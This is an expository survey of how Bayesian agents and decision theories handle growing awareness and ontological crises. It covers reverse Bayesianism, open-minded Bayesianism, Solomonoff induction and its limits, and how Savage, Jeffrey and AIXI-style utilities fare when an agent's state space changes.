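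For example, you might match the old possibility "Bob, a tenant" to the new "Bob", and the old "lion, tails" to the new "tails". Keeping the ratios between the probabilities of the matched possibilities then gives the answers we wanted. But the two cases now differ in how the possibilities are matched, and the agent has to choose the matching. Roussos proposes that agents should match conservatively, preserving whatever earlier reasoning the new idea hasn't disturbed, and calls this a partial proposal. De Blanc's translation map raised the same difficulty for goals, since the old numbers didn't determine which new cell was the old cell 3.

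### Why the arguments for conditioning do not settle the matter

Pettigrew looks for the right rule by taking six arguments that support conditioning when an agent learns a fact and applying them to cases where its awareness grows. Between them, the six arguments support three different rules for those cases.

Two of the arguments compare plans for responding to evidence. The best plan has the highest expected value by your present probabilities, where the value may be money or the accuracy of your beliefs. To calculate this, you need to know what you would learn in each state you consider possible. Those states don't specify how your awareness might grow, so you can't do the calculation. These arguments therefore impose no constraint, a result Pettigrew calls Anything Goes.

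Two others show that your present probabilities should be a weighted average of the ones you might have later if you follow your plan. Otherwise someone could offer you bets, some now and some later, that together guarantee a loss. This condition, the Weak Reflection Principle, does apply to awareness growth, but it allows some strange plans. Suppose you think Jan is equally likely to be on the left or the right. You plan to lower your probability for "left" to 5/12 if you come to distinguish socialists from communists, and to raise it to 7/12 if you come to distinguish two kinds of conservative. The plan meets the condition because 5/12 and 7/12 average to 1/2, although you have no reason for either change.

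The principle can't rule out any single response, because your plan could always have included another response that balanced it.

The last two arguments don't involve plans. They use the old probabilities to calculate which new ones have the highest expected value. In a refinement, the old probabilities themselves come out best, so the total probability of each old possibility should stay the same. Pettigrew calls this Conservatism and thinks it too strict, because it rules out the move from thirds to quarters. In an expansion, the old probabilities don't cover all the cases, so they can't be used to calculate an expected value, and any new probabilities are again allowed.

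Pettigrew points out that even the strict result assumes that your old probabilities still have authority for you. He thinks they have it only as long as you see the world through them, and a new possibility can make you stand back and reconsider them. This typically happens when you realise that you would have started with different probabilities if you had known about the possibility. The effect is usually local. Thinking of leftists may make you reconsider Jan's politics, but it won't change your beliefs about what you had for breakfast.

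Evidence can also make you doubt your old probabilities, but Pettigrew thinks this is much rarer, because you have usually considered beforehand that you might get that evidence. He thinks there is no rule about when old probabilities should lose their authority, only facts about when they do.

This seems to let people change their minds for no reason, and there is an argument that doing so is always a mistake. Suppose you give rain a probability of 0.2 today and 0.6 later, having learned nothing in between. We can measure a probability's inaccuracy by its squared distance from the truth, which is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't.

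| | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, then 0.6 | 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80 | 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40 |
| 0.4 both times | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 |

Staying at 0.4 would have been more accurate whatever happened. Pettigrew replies that this would matter if you were choosing all your beliefs in advance. But by the later time, you have already held the 0.2 belief and can't change that. Keeping 0.2 will be more accurate if the day is dry, and moving to 0.6 will be more accurate if it rains, so neither choice is certain to be a mistake.

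The Weak Reflection Principle may have more force for changes that an agent expects. If every change in awareness you thought possible would make you less confident that Jan is on the left, your present probability couldn't be an average of the later ones, so you should lower it now. Stefánsson draws a similar contrast in the abstract of a talk at Stockholm University, based on joint work with Steele. He argues that there are hardly any general constraints on how a rational agent responds when its awareness grows, but surprisingly strict ones on how it can expect to respond to growth it anticipates.

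### Adding hypotheses while the evidence comes in

So far the agent has changed its space once, but in science and statistics people propose new hypotheses while the data are still arriving. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) designed open-minded Bayesianism for this situation. Each hypothesis gives a probability to every possible sequence of observations, and the agent can add new hypotheses to its list. De Heide (2021), in *Bayesian learning*, describes several versions of this approach and asks whether they still lead the agent to the truth.

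In the "vocal" version, the list includes a catch-all with an indefinite prior and likelihood, which the agent represents with symbols in all its calculations. De Heide objects that it is unclear what these symbols mean. If the catch-all's prior has no definite value, there may be no fact about whether it is large enough to give a new hypothesis a probability of 0.3.

The "silent" version avoids the symbols by treating every probability as conditional on the current list. When the agent adds a new hypothesis, it assigns that hypothesis a probability *p* and multiplies the others by 1 − *p*. This preserves the ratios between the old hypotheses' probabilities, as reverse Bayesianism requires.

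For example, suppose the agent with the slippery four-cell model has made ten runs along the corridor when someone suggests there might be five cells, and the agent gives this a probability of 0.1. The result of each further run has a probability of 1 in the five-cell model and about 0.2 in the old one, so three more runs raise the probability of five cells to 93 per cent.

A standard Bayesian whose list of hypotheses is countable and contains the truth converges on the truth with probability 1. De Heide proves that agents in Wenmackers and Romeijn's versions of open-minded Bayesianism all lack this guarantee, even once the true hypothesis has joined their list. They can fail to converge because they may keep adding hypotheses made to fit the data.

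For example, a coin is fair, and "the coin is fair" is on the silent agent's list from the start. Before each toss, someone proposes a new hypothesis, that the tosses were bound to come out exactly as they have so far and that all the rest will be heads. The agent gives each new hypothesis a probability of 0.5, so it always expects heads with a probability of at least 0.75, with 0.5 from the new hypothesis and at least 0.25 from the others. Each time tails comes up, all the false hypotheses fail and the agent becomes certain that the coin is fair, but someone proposes another false hypothesis before the next toss. The agent's predictions therefore never settle at 0.5.

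Giving new hypotheses small priors doesn't solve the problem if they get credit for fitting old data. A fair coin gives any particular sequence of twenty tosses a probability of about one in a million, but a hypothesis written afterwards to match the sequence gives it a probability of 1. Even if the new hypothesis has a prior a thousand times smaller than that of "the coin is fair", it ends up about a thousand times more probable. The ratio between the two likelihoods doubles with every toss, so a hypothesis written after more tosses can have a smaller prior and still mislead the agent.

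De Heide's "forward-looking" version removes the advantage a new hypothesis gets from fitting past data. New hypotheses must take their priors from a limited reserve, the catch-all, and the agent treats each one as if it had predicted the past data as well as the agent did. A hypothesis with a prior of one in a thousand therefore starts at one in a thousand and can gain probability only by predicting later data. De Heide proves that this agent converges on the truth once the true hypothesis is on its list, whatever other hypotheses people propose.

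The drawback is that the forward-looking agent ignores evidence that may be good. If it counted the ten earlier runs along the corridor, the five-cell hypothesis would go from 0.1 to near certainty at once. Instead, it starts the hypothesis at 0.1 and waits for more runs. This only causes a short delay in a corridor, but it could be a serious loss for a hypothesis about something that happened only once. Earman's worry about a shrinking reserve also applies, since a true hypothesis that arrives late may have to start with a very low probability.

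### How much the old beliefs still determine

These constraints are weaker than conditioning because they leave you to choose some probabilities yourself. When you learn that Jan is not a conservative, your old probabilities determine all the new ones. When you think of a new possibility, "leftist", and keep the ratios between your old probabilities, you have to choose the probability of "leftist". If the ratios can change too, you have to choose three of the four probabilities, and the last follows because they add up to 1. Pettigrew concludes that no general rule fixes the answer as conditioning does, and Steele and Stefánsson reach a similar conclusion by a different route.

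Some answers are still more reasonable than others. It would be silly to let hearing about Stonehenge convince you that a fair coin favours tails. The reason is what you know about coins, which the rules we have considered don't take into account.

Reverse Bayesianism and Awareness Rigidity also need some propositions to stay the same through the change, since they compare a proposition's old probability with its new one. When you replace the left-right scale with questions about policy, no propositions carry over, so there are no ratios to keep. Open-minded Bayesianism can handle more cases, because its hypotheses may be about entirely different things as long as they all make predictions about the same observations. You could still compare the two ways of describing Jan by how well each predicts what she says at dinner.

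## Would a universal hypothesis space make every change an ordinary update?

The corridor agent could discover the fifth cell by conditioning if the five-cell model were on its list from the start. Suppose it initially assigns probability 0.99 to a four-cell corridor where steps fail at an unknown rate, and 0.01 to a five-cell corridor where steps never fail. The calculation below extends de Blanc's example and is not in his paper.

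The five-cell model gives a probability of 1 to the readings that every run produces. The four-cell model gives them at most 27/128, whatever the failure rate, so each run multiplies the odds on five cells by at least 128/27, or about 4.74. Those odds start at 1 to 99, and 4.74 cubed is about 106, so after three runs the agent considers five cells more likely than four. The agent actually learns a little faster than this, because within the four-cell model it at first spreads its confidence over failure rates that fit the readings badly.

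| Runs so far | Probability of five cells |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 39% |
| 3 | 78% |
| 4 | 95% |
| 5 | 99% |

The agent has changed its ontology by an ordinary update. It had chosen the 0.01 before it took its first step, so it did not have to choose a probability for a new hypothesis.

Logarithmic loss can measure how much an agent's initial doubt about the truth worsens its predictions. An agent that gave probability *p* to what then happens loses −log₂ *p* bits, which is one bit for a probability of a half and two bits for a quarter. An agent that was certain of five cells from the start would lose nothing. The agent that initially gave five cells a probability of 0.01 loses at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, in total, however many runs it makes. Without the five-cell model, it would lose at least 2.2 bits on every run.

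In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) proves the general rule that if an agent gives a hypothesis a prior weight of *w*, its total loss on any sequence of observations is at most −log *w* greater than that of someone who believed the hypothesis from the start. This is because the agent's probability for a sequence is a weighted sum over its hypotheses, so it is at least *w* times the probability that this hypothesis gives the sequence.

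Preparing a whole family of ontologies in advance, as De Blanc suggests, therefore adds little to an agent's log loss. An agent might give weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to corridors of four, five, six and more cells. A corridor of 23 cells is twentieth in this series, so having to discover it adds at most 20 bits to the agent's total log loss. But if the corridor forks, no member of the family fits, and the agent will again settle on the least bad of its false models. To avoid this, it would need a list of every structure the world could have.

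### A list of every computable world

Ray Solomonoff, who founded algorithmic information theory, proposed something close to such a list in 1964. In his setup, everything the agent observes is written as a string of 0s and 1s. A hypothesis is a rule that gives a probability to every finite string, and it is computable if a program can calculate those probabilities. Hypotheses describing corridors of any length, with or without forks and failed steps, are computable. There are infinitely many computable hypotheses, but they can be numbered, so a prior can give each one a positive weight and keep the total at 1. Such a prior is called a universal prior.

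Solomonoff based the weights on the length of programs. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* describes the idea in terms of a universal machine, which is a computer that can run any program, receiving its input from fair coin flips. The universal prior probability of a string *x*, written M(*x*), is the probability that the machine's output begins with *x*. Coin flips produce a particular 10-bit program about once in a thousand tries and a particular 20-bit program about once in a million, so short programs have most of the weight. If K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for a hypothesis μ, then for every string *x*

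M(*x*) ≥ 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> × μ(*x*).

This inequality limits the agent's total error. Suppose the world follows a deterministic program of K bits. Then M gives the string the agent has seen so far a probability of at least 2<sup>−K</sup>, however long the string is. That probability is the product of the probabilities the agent gave to each digit just before it appeared. Each time the agent gives the correct digit a probability of a half or less, the product falls by at least half, so this can happen at most K times. If the program is 100 bits long, the agent makes at most 100 such errors, even in an endless sequence.

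If the world includes chance, the limit applies to the squared differences between the agent's probabilities and the true ones. Their expected total over all time is at most about K(μ) × ln 2, or 0.69 for each bit of the program. Even someone who knew the true probabilities would make wrong guesses in such a world. If they made 2,500, the universal predictor would make more, but only on the order of 50 more (the square root of 2,500), according to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*.

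These limits don't show when the agent's errors will happen, and they can be very loose. Suppose a sequence starts with a million random bits and then repeats them forever. Its shortest program has about a million bits, so the limit allows about a million errors. But once the agent has seen the first million bits, it only has to learn that they repeat. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) gives a tighter limit for this situation, based on how long a program must be if it can use the observations so far.

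If the world is computable, an agent with a universal prior would never have to think of a new hypothesis about its observations, so it would not need a catch-all or reverse Bayesianism. Before it saw its first clock, it would already have given positive weight to a program that predicts clock readings by the rules of special relativity, and to a program for every rival theory.

The proviso is an assumption about nature. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that computable hypotheses include essentially any conceivable natural environment, since anyone who can describe precisely what happens can write a program for it. Sterkenburg replies that this commits us to the view that we can only encounter sequences produced by a computation, a view that is hard to evaluate.

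The assumption can fail without much harm. Suppose a coin lands heads with a probability whose decimal digits no program can calculate. The true hypothesis is then missing from the list, but a simple program can estimate the probability from past tosses with increasing accuracy. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* shows that a universal predictor does at least as well as any such program, apart from a fixed amount of extra error. So the agent only needs the world to be predictable by some program, not generated by one.

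### The agent that never abandons its ontology

An informal typology that Stuart Armstrong posted on LessWrong in October 2011 ranks ontological crises by how badly they might disrupt an artificial agent's goals. One reader replied that the kind of agent Armstrong described would not have such a crisis. If a designer states both the agent's prior and its utility function in the same ontology, the agent can never abandon that ontology. It can only become increasingly confused or, if its prior is expressive enough, model the new observations in the old terms. In both cases, the utility function still applies unchanged.

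The agent that knows only the slippery four-cell corridor is of the confused kind. An example of the other kind is an agent whose prior also allows for wide cells, which take two steps to cross. It can explain its readings perfectly by supposing that cell 3 is wide. Cell 4 still has a utility of 1, so the agent walks to the right end and stays there.

A universal prior covers every computable world, so an agent with one could always find a model that fits its observations, though the model might be strange. An agent whose ontology consists of classical atoms could account for quantum experiments by supposing that a vast classical computer calculates the results and sends them to the agent's sensors. If the agent's goal was to keep a room warm, that goal would now refer to the computer's atoms, and it isn't clear which of them would be "the room".

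The reader acknowledged this kind of problem, in which a utility function written by people may no longer correspond to reality in the way they intended. The argument is right that such an agent always has a defined goal, but that goal may no longer be about anything its designers care about. The reader also thought it unlikely that anyone would build an agent by writing its prior and utility function in the same ontology.

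### Why no program can be a universal learner

Legg writes in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that we could well consider the problem of sequence prediction solved if Solomonoff's model were computable, but it isn't. A program can list all possible programs, but some of them run forever without producing an answer, and no general method can pick these out. So no program can work through the list and add up the weighted probabilities.

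An argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows that a cleverer design could not avoid this obstacle. Putnam made the argument in 1963 against the inductive logic of Rudolf Carnap, who had tried to find formal rules for learning from experience. Sterkenburg reconstructs it as a conflict between two conditions on a learning method.

1. It eventually learns to predict every computable sequence.
2. It is itself computable.

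Suppose a method meets the second condition. Then we can write a program that runs the method to get its probabilities for the next digit, outputs a digit with a probability of a half or less, adds that digit to the sequence, and repeats. The sequence is computable, because this program generates it, but the method never learns to predict it.

For example, a learner might estimate the probability that the next digit is 1 as (number of 1s so far + 1) / (number of digits so far + 2). If the learner gives both digits equal probability, the program chooses 1.

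| Digits so far | Learner's probability of 1 | Next digit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 3/5 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

The result is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, an obvious pattern. The learner loses at least one bit on every digit, whereas someone who expected the digits to alternate would lose nothing. We could improve the learner by giving half of its confidence to "the digits alternate, starting with 1". But if we apply the procedure to the improved learner, it produces 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which this learner can't predict either. However we improve the learner, the procedure produces a sequence that the new learner can't predict.

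Any agent we could build will therefore fail to learn some computable worlds by conditioning alone. Putnam's argument doesn't show how often an agent would meet such a world. The sequence in the proof comes from a program that contains a copy of the learner and outputs the opposite of what the learner predicts, and no ordinary corridor behaves like that. An agent that considers a million kinds of corridor may never meet one it can't learn, but this isn't guaranteed.

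Solomonoff and the mathematician Leonid Levin tried to avoid the difficulty by weakening the second condition. They allowed the hypotheses to include programs that stop producing output, so nobody has to pick out the faulty ones. A computer can then approximate M(*x*) from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer, adding the weight of each one whose output begins with *x*. The estimate never goes down and gets as close to the true value as we like, but we never know how close it is. This wider class of hypotheses does contain a universal member.

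The same problem arises when the agent makes a prediction. The probability that the next digit is 1 is M(*x* followed by 1) divided by M(*x*). The agent's estimates of these two values only go up, but their ratio can rise or fall. It might start as 0.02/0.05 = 0.4, rise to 0.03/0.05 = 0.6 and then fall to 0.03/0.10 = 0.3. Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that the predictions can't be calculated from below, and Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof that uses another sequence designed to defeat the predictor. The estimated ratio eventually settles, but the agent can never be sure that it has.

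An agent that has to act must eventually stop calculating. If it follows a computable rule about when to stop, the whole method is computable and Putnam's argument applies. If it has no such rule, we haven't described a method that anyone could use.

### Does it help to come close?

Defenders of Solomonoff's theory often treat the universal prior as an ideal that real learners can approximate. Sterkenburg considers the advice to approximate it too weak to be of much use. For any computable method, we can choose a universal machine and a limit on its running time so that the method counts as an approximation of the ideal. By this standard, even the agent that knows only the four-cell corridor is approximating a universal prior. An agent that follows the advice should include as many hypotheses as it can, but it gets no guidance on which to leave out.

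A predictor can also be close to the ideal on average but badly wrong in a particular world. As a simplified example, suppose a world has a 20-bit program, so the universal prior gives its history a probability of about one in a million. If 1,000 of a perfect universal predictor's predictions along that history are replaced with fifty-fifty, the expected loss under the prior rises by only about a thousandth of a bit. But in the world where that history happens, the total squared error on those predictions is 500, while the limit for the original predictor is about 14. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves a result of this kind and shows that the damage can grow exponentially with the length of the world's program. This matters for changes of ontology because the history that requires a new ontology is often one that the agent thought very improbable.

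The choice of universal machine also matters. Any universal machine can imitate any other, so switching between two machines lengthens each program by at most a fixed amount, but there is no limit on how large that amount can be for different pairs of machines. On some machines, the program for a five-cell corridor might be 1,000 bits longer than the one for the slippery four-cell corridor. The agent would then need about 440 runs to change its mind, compared with three for an agent that started at 0.01. The limits on total error hold for both machines, so they give no reason to prefer one to the other.

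According to *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), supporters of the theory therefore face a problem whichever version they choose. The uncomputable ideal can't guide scientific inference or the design of agents. Computable approximations don't behave like the ideal in the long run, so supporters who turn to them can't answer the worry about the choice of machine by saying that the differences it makes eventually disappear.

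### Two programs with the same predictions

If someone solved all these problems and gave the corridor agent a true universal prior, the agent would soon predict its readings perfectly, but it could do so with more than one model. Cell 3 of the old corridor might be wide and take two steps to cross, or cell 2 might. Both models have five positions in a row, with the same reading at each position, so they predict the same result for every possible series of moves, and conditioning can never change the ratio of their probabilities.

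If the agent's goal is to stand at the right end, this makes no difference. If its goal is to stand in cell 3, the third and fourth positions are equally good under the first model, but only the fourth satisfies the goal under the second. If the prior gave the two models equal weight, standing in the third position would always be worth half as much as standing in the fourth. This is close to the 0.496 in de Blanc's translation.

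The computer scientist Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses the universal prior, avoids the difficulty because its goal is about its own inputs. It tries to maximize a reward signal, which every program on its list has to predict. If an agent's goal is about the corridor itself, the universal prior determines which readings to expect but not which part of the winning program represents cell 3.

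A commenter on Ngo's *Why I'm not a Bayesian* gives an extreme example of a mismatch between a model and the world. A programmer could build a Bayesian reasoner that is certain it lives in the Game of Life, a simple simulation of square cells that switch on and off, and then feed it webcam images. The reasoner would follow the rules of probability correctly, but its variables would not represent anything in the room.

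### Ngo's objection and a Bayesian reply

In the essay that commenter was discussing, Richard Ngo argues that Bayesianism describes only a special case of good reasoning, in which we have already constructed all the relevant models, exactly one of them is completely true, and we only need to decide which. He thinks that most of the work of science is constructing the models, and that Bayesianism explains almost nothing about how to do this.

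He supports this by pointing out that one bit of evidence rules out half of the possibilities, so 1,000 bits are enough to pick out one possibility from 2<sup>1000</sup>, far more than the number of atoms in the visible universe. If everyone with a doctorate in fundamental physics had contributed just one usable bit about how to unify quantum physics and general relativity, he says, we would have solved the problem many times over. He thinks we haven't because physicists don't yet have the right theory to test. Similarly, in the corridor, the agent that lacks the five-cell model gains nothing from a million runs, while the agent that has it needs three.

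Ngo considers Solomonoff induction as a possible answer, because its hypotheses include every computable model. But he thinks it is too different from anything a realistic agent could do to count as idealised thinking, and would call it a different kind of thing that happens to reach the same result in the infinite limit. An earlier post, *Against strong bayesianism*, makes the point with Blockhead, an imaginary machine that answers every question correctly for a million years without doing anything like reasoning. Studying Blockhead would not teach us much about how an intelligent agent works.

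The comparison is fair if the theory is meant to explain how anyone arrives at a new idea, because a universal predictor starts with every hypothesis it will ever use. But the theory can still be useful as a standard for judging results. The 6.6-bit limit for the corridor agent is guaranteed whether or not the agent reasons like a human.

The commenter who described the Game of Life reasoner follows the physicist E. T. Jaynes in holding that a proposition has a probability only within some model of the world. On this view, a reasoner can compare several models and test them against evidence like any other hypotheses. The commenter agrees with Ngo that it is better to think in terms of large models than separate small propositions, and that Bayesianism offers little or no guidance on how to build such models. But the commenter sees no reason to give up Bayesianism, since it doesn't prevent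 anyone from building them. Another reader objected that this misses the main problem, because no meaningful probability can be assigned to a proposition that a model can't express.

The reply is convincing for a person who has already thought of two models and has to choose between them. The commenter and Ngo both say that the Bayesian rules don't specify how someone with one model comes up with a second. They disagree mainly about whether that makes Bayesianism a poor foundation or just an incomplete one.

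They also disagree about vague claims. Suppose a friend says that humanity will be extinct in 100 years, and you ask whether it would count if people had changed themselves into another species or uploaded their minds to computers. Ngo thinks there may be no fact about what your friend meant, because your friend had never considered these possibilities. The commenter would treat the meaning as a hidden variable, about which a Bayesian may stay uncertain even after learning the complete physical state of the world. Similarly, in a standard model of a gas, temperature is a hidden variable that governs how fast the particles move, and knowing every particle's speed still leaves a little uncertainty about the temperature. A universal prior would not remove this kind of uncertainty, because it gives probabilities to observations, and by assumption no observation would reveal what "extinct" was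 supposed to cover.

Cole, another participant, defended AIXI against Ngo in the same discussion but later came to doubt that agents that are part of their world can ever count on having the truth among their hypotheses. Cole also thought it seemed impossible to construct a universal mixture from programs with limited running time. Cole now sees Bayesian learning as one particularly principled method among several for combining the advice of many experts, but still supports it in many cases, especially where someone can write down a reasonable class of hypotheses that contains the truth.

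## When does a new state space leave goals undefined?

Suppose you rent a flat and are wondering whether to buy one. Steele and Stefánsson use this case to show how a set of states can grow. At first you consider two states, one in which your rent goes up and one in which it doesn't, and your only concern is to make ends meet. Then it occurs to you that the landlord might sell the flat. This expands the set, but you don't have to change your goal, because you can work out whether you could pay your bills if the landlord sold, as you could in the other two states.

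It is different if you also care about having a home. You had a home in both of the old states, so you never had to decide how bad losing it would be compared with paying a higher rent. You now need both the probability of a sale and a value for what would follow from it. An estate agent could tell you how often landlords sell, but can't tell you how much you would mind losing your home.

A change of state space and a crisis of goals are therefore different events, and whether the first leads to the second depends on what the goal is about. We can write the utility of a state *s* as

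U(*s*) = g(f(*s*)),

where f(*s*) is the feature of the state that the agent cares about, and g is how much the agent wants each value of that feature. If f is your bank balance, it has a value in every new state, and g already covers it. If f also includes where you live, the new state gives it the value "nowhere", which g doesn't cover. De Blanc's agent that wants a region to have a certain temperature is worse off, because its new quantum description may not contain f at all. The old utilities also don't show which feature the agent cared about, which is why de Blanc's translation map could not determine what had become of old cell 3.

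Ordinary learning can make a goal pointless without making it undefined. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, gives the example of trying to find a sister who doesn't exist. Suppose an agent assigns a utility of 1 to finding its owner's sister and 0 to everything else, and its state space has always included states in which there is no sister. If it learns by conditioning that there isn't one, every remaining state has a utility of 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another. But it can still calculate each action's expected utility, which an agent in an ontological crisis cannot do.

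### Expansion, refinement and replacement

Take the wrapped book again, which you think is a novel or a collection of poems. Suppose you value a novel at 11 and poems at 10. When you first hear of short stories, you have no value for them, and your other two values don't imply one. You can add one without changing the other two, because utilities, unlike probabilities, have no fixed total.

Now suppose you discover that some poems are in prose, which is a refinement. You think that if the book is poems, there is an 80 per cent chance that they are in verse. If poems as a whole are still worth 10 to you, the value of verse, V, and the value of prose poems, R, must satisfy

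0.8V + 0.2R = 10.

Suppose you value a book of poems at 10 and a novel at 11, and then learn that poems can be verse or prose poems. Your old value fixes only the average of the two new values. If you don't care about the form, both are worth 10. But if 80% of books of poems are verse, verse could also be worth 12 and prose poems 2. The choice between these values affects what you do once you know more. If a friend offers you a novel for your book, and you know only that yours is poems, you should accept. If you find out before the swap that it is verse, you should still accept if verse is worth 10 to you, but refuse if it is worth 12.

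The average value of a category barely constrains the value of its rare members. The LessWrong entry *ontology identification* describes an agent that tries to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. When the agent learns about neutrons, it discovers that some carbon atoms, called carbon-14, have two extra neutrons but form the same chemical bonds. It must then decide whether diamond made from these atoms counts. Only about one carbon atom in a trillion is carbon-14 in nature, so the agent could value such an atom at 1, 0 or minus a million, and the average value of a carbon atom would hardly change.

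The entry compares this with the question of how much to care about chimpanzees. People are used to valuing whole human minds. Once we learn that minds have parts, we find that chimpanzees have some of the same parts, but with a smaller frontal cortex and no recursive language. Even if we knew all the facts about their brains, we would still have to decide whether "person", in the sense that matters to us, includes them, because our attitude to ordinary people doesn't settle the question.

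Some refinements don't affect goals. The conservationist who is thinking of releasing a moth cares only about weeds and pests. Distinguishing drought years from other years may help her predict what the moth will do, but a dead cactus is worth the same to her in either.

The old average may also need to change. Perhaps you valued poems at 10 because you were thinking only of verse. If verse is worth 10, prose poems are worth 2, and a fifth of poems are prose poems, then poems are worth 8.4 on average, and you should now trade one for something worth 9, which you would have refused before. The old value doesn't show whether you had implicitly allowed for prose poems. The same problem arises for beliefs, because thinking of a new distinction can give you a reason to change the old total probabilities.

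When you replace the left-right scale with three questions about policy, even the average disappears, because "liberal" is no longer a state or a set of states. If you still believe in the labels, you can use the earlier estimates of how many people in each group want more immigration to value the magazine as a present for Jan. It is worth about 7.6 if she wants more immigration. If you have given up the labels, the 10 in your table for giving a liberal the magazine is no longer the value of any outcome. Steele and Stefánsson suspect that learning in which new concepts replace old ones would depart radically from the learning that decision theory was designed to describe, and may be beyond its scope.

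### Values for complete outcomes

What happens to a goal also depends on what the agent's utility or reward is defined over. Savage's theory assigns utilities to fully described outcomes, and Richard Jeffrey's assigns them to propositions. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, gets its rewards through its inputs.

| What has a value | Expansion | Refinement | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete outcomes (Savage) | Old values stay, but new outcomes have none | Old values no longer apply if the new distinction matters | Values survive only for outcomes the agent can still describe |
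| Propositions (Jeffrey) | Old values stay, but new propositions have none | Each old value fixes the average of its parts | Values survive only for propositions that survive |
| Percepts (AIXI) | No effect | No effect | No effect if the percepts stay the same |

In Savage's theory, an option is a function that gives an outcome for each state, and utilities belong to the outcomes. An agent can therefore discover a new state without needing a new utility. If you have already decided how bad it would be to be homeless, that utility also covers the possibility that the landlord moves into the flat himself, because it leads to the same outcome. Steele and Stefánsson note, however, that a new state often brings a new outcome with it, as the sale of the flat did.

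Refinement is harder to handle in Savage's theory. His outcomes have to be specific in every way that matters to the agent. If you care whether poems are in verse, "I own a book of poems" was never a proper outcome, and the 10 you assigned to it was not a proper utility. The theory doesn't assign probabilities to parts of an outcome, so it doesn't even require the new values to average 10, and you have to fill in that part of the table again.

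Savage also assumes that the agent has preferences between all functions from states to outcomes. With two states and two outcomes there are four such functions, and with three of each there are 27. In one of the 27, you live in the rented flat after the landlord has sold it and it is no longer available. Steele and Stefánsson point out that no choice could reveal what an agent thinks of an option it considers impossible. An agent that becomes aware of new states and outcomes would need many more preferences of this kind.

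The problem is most severe if each outcome is a complete description of the physical universe. Abram Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, calls this view "reductive utility". If the universe is described in terms of quarks and an agent cares about beauty, its utility function has to be able to detect beauty in an arrangement of quarks. If physicists then replace quarks with something else in their theory, the agent needs a new detector, although it may have learned nothing new about beauty.

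### Values for propositions

Jeffrey's theory gives a value, which he called a desirability, to any proposition the agent can consider, including vague ones. If *A* and *B* exclude each other, their desirabilities must satisfy

D(*A* or *B*) = [P(*A*) × D(*A*) + P(*B*) × D(*B*)] / [P(*A*) + P(*B*)].

For example, the 10 in the equation for verse and prose poems was already a legitimate value before you distinguished the two. This differs from Savage's theory because Jeffrey's agent never needs to describe an outcome completely before valuing it.

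Demski defends a version of this theory that also draws on the mathematician Ethan Bolker. It may contain no complete worlds at all, because any event may leave something unspecified. The agent starts with what it can think about, so tables and chairs have the same standing as quarks, and the agent doesn't need to work out a table's value from the values of arrangements of quarks. If you want Jan to come to dinner, "Jan comes to dinner" has its own value, which it can keep when your theory of matter changes.

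Demski illustrates the difference with an agent that gets 10 if it ever presses a certain button and −10 if it never does. No finite number of days without a press shows that the agent never will, so a program that examines a complete history day by day may run forever without finding the utility. But the agent can still calculate an expected utility from its beliefs. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.4 to pressing the button on the first day, 0.2 to the second, 0.1 to the third and so on, which leaves 0.2 for never. The expected utility is 6. If the first day passes without a press, it falls to about 3.3, and after a second day without a press, it falls to 0. These beliefs may be wrong. Demski accepts that when waiting has some benefit, an agent might reasonably go on believing that it will press the button one day and never do so.

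A reviewer of Demski's post agrees that it is a problem if an agent needs a new utility function whenever its theory of physics changes, but finds only a hint of a solution in Jeffrey's theory. The reviewer says a complete solution would have to specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions and how it updates their desirabilities as it learns. The reviewer also argues that infra-Bayesian physicalism offers a way to solve the problem while keeping utility functions, although it has drawbacks of its own. The reviewer seems right that Jeffrey's theory is incomplete. If an agent can still consider "this region is at 20 degrees" after it learns quantum physics, the proposition keeps its desirability. If the new language can't express the proposition, its old desirability is of no use. Jeffrey's theory doesn't determine which of these happens.

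Jeffrey's agent also has no value for short stories when it first thinks of them, unless it already had a catch-all. Suppose it valued "something else" at 5, and now thinks that if the book is something else, there is a 70 per cent chance it is short stories. If it values stories at 8, the rest of the catch-all must be worth −2 on average to keep the overall average at 5. The catch-all makes the expansion a refinement for the agent's goals as well as its beliefs, with the same freedom to divide the old value as in other refinements.

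It isn't obvious how you could have arrived at the value of 5 for the catch-all. The philosopher Laurie Paul doubts that people can evaluate experiences they aren't acquainted with, and thinks they can go only by how much they value discovery in general. Karni and Vierø treat the value of a catch-all as how much the agent likes surprises. Steele and Stefánsson think it can rest on ordinary evidence. Without any special attitude to surprise, a policy-maker may expect the unforeseen effects of cooling the planet to be bad because those of major new technologies have often disrupted nature and society. This argument is convincing when the unknown outcome resembles past ones in the respects she cares about, but it gives her only a value for the whole category. She still has to evaluate each new outcome when she becomes aware of it.

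Steele and Stefánsson explain a further drawback of Jeffrey's theory. Unless an agent's preferences are unbounded, an observer can usually represent them in two ways. For most pairs of unrelated propositions, the agent is more confident of the first in one representation and of the second in the other. So no one could work out the 0.8 in the poetry equation from your choices alone. To check that you kept the average when you divided the value of "poems" between verse and prose, an observer would have to know your beliefs from some other source.

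### Rewards for percepts

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) formally describes agents like AIXI. In each cycle, the agent chooses an action and receives a percept consisting of an observation and a reward. A policy assigns an action to every possible history of actions and percepts. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so it averages over a countable class of them and chooses the policy with the highest expected total future reward.

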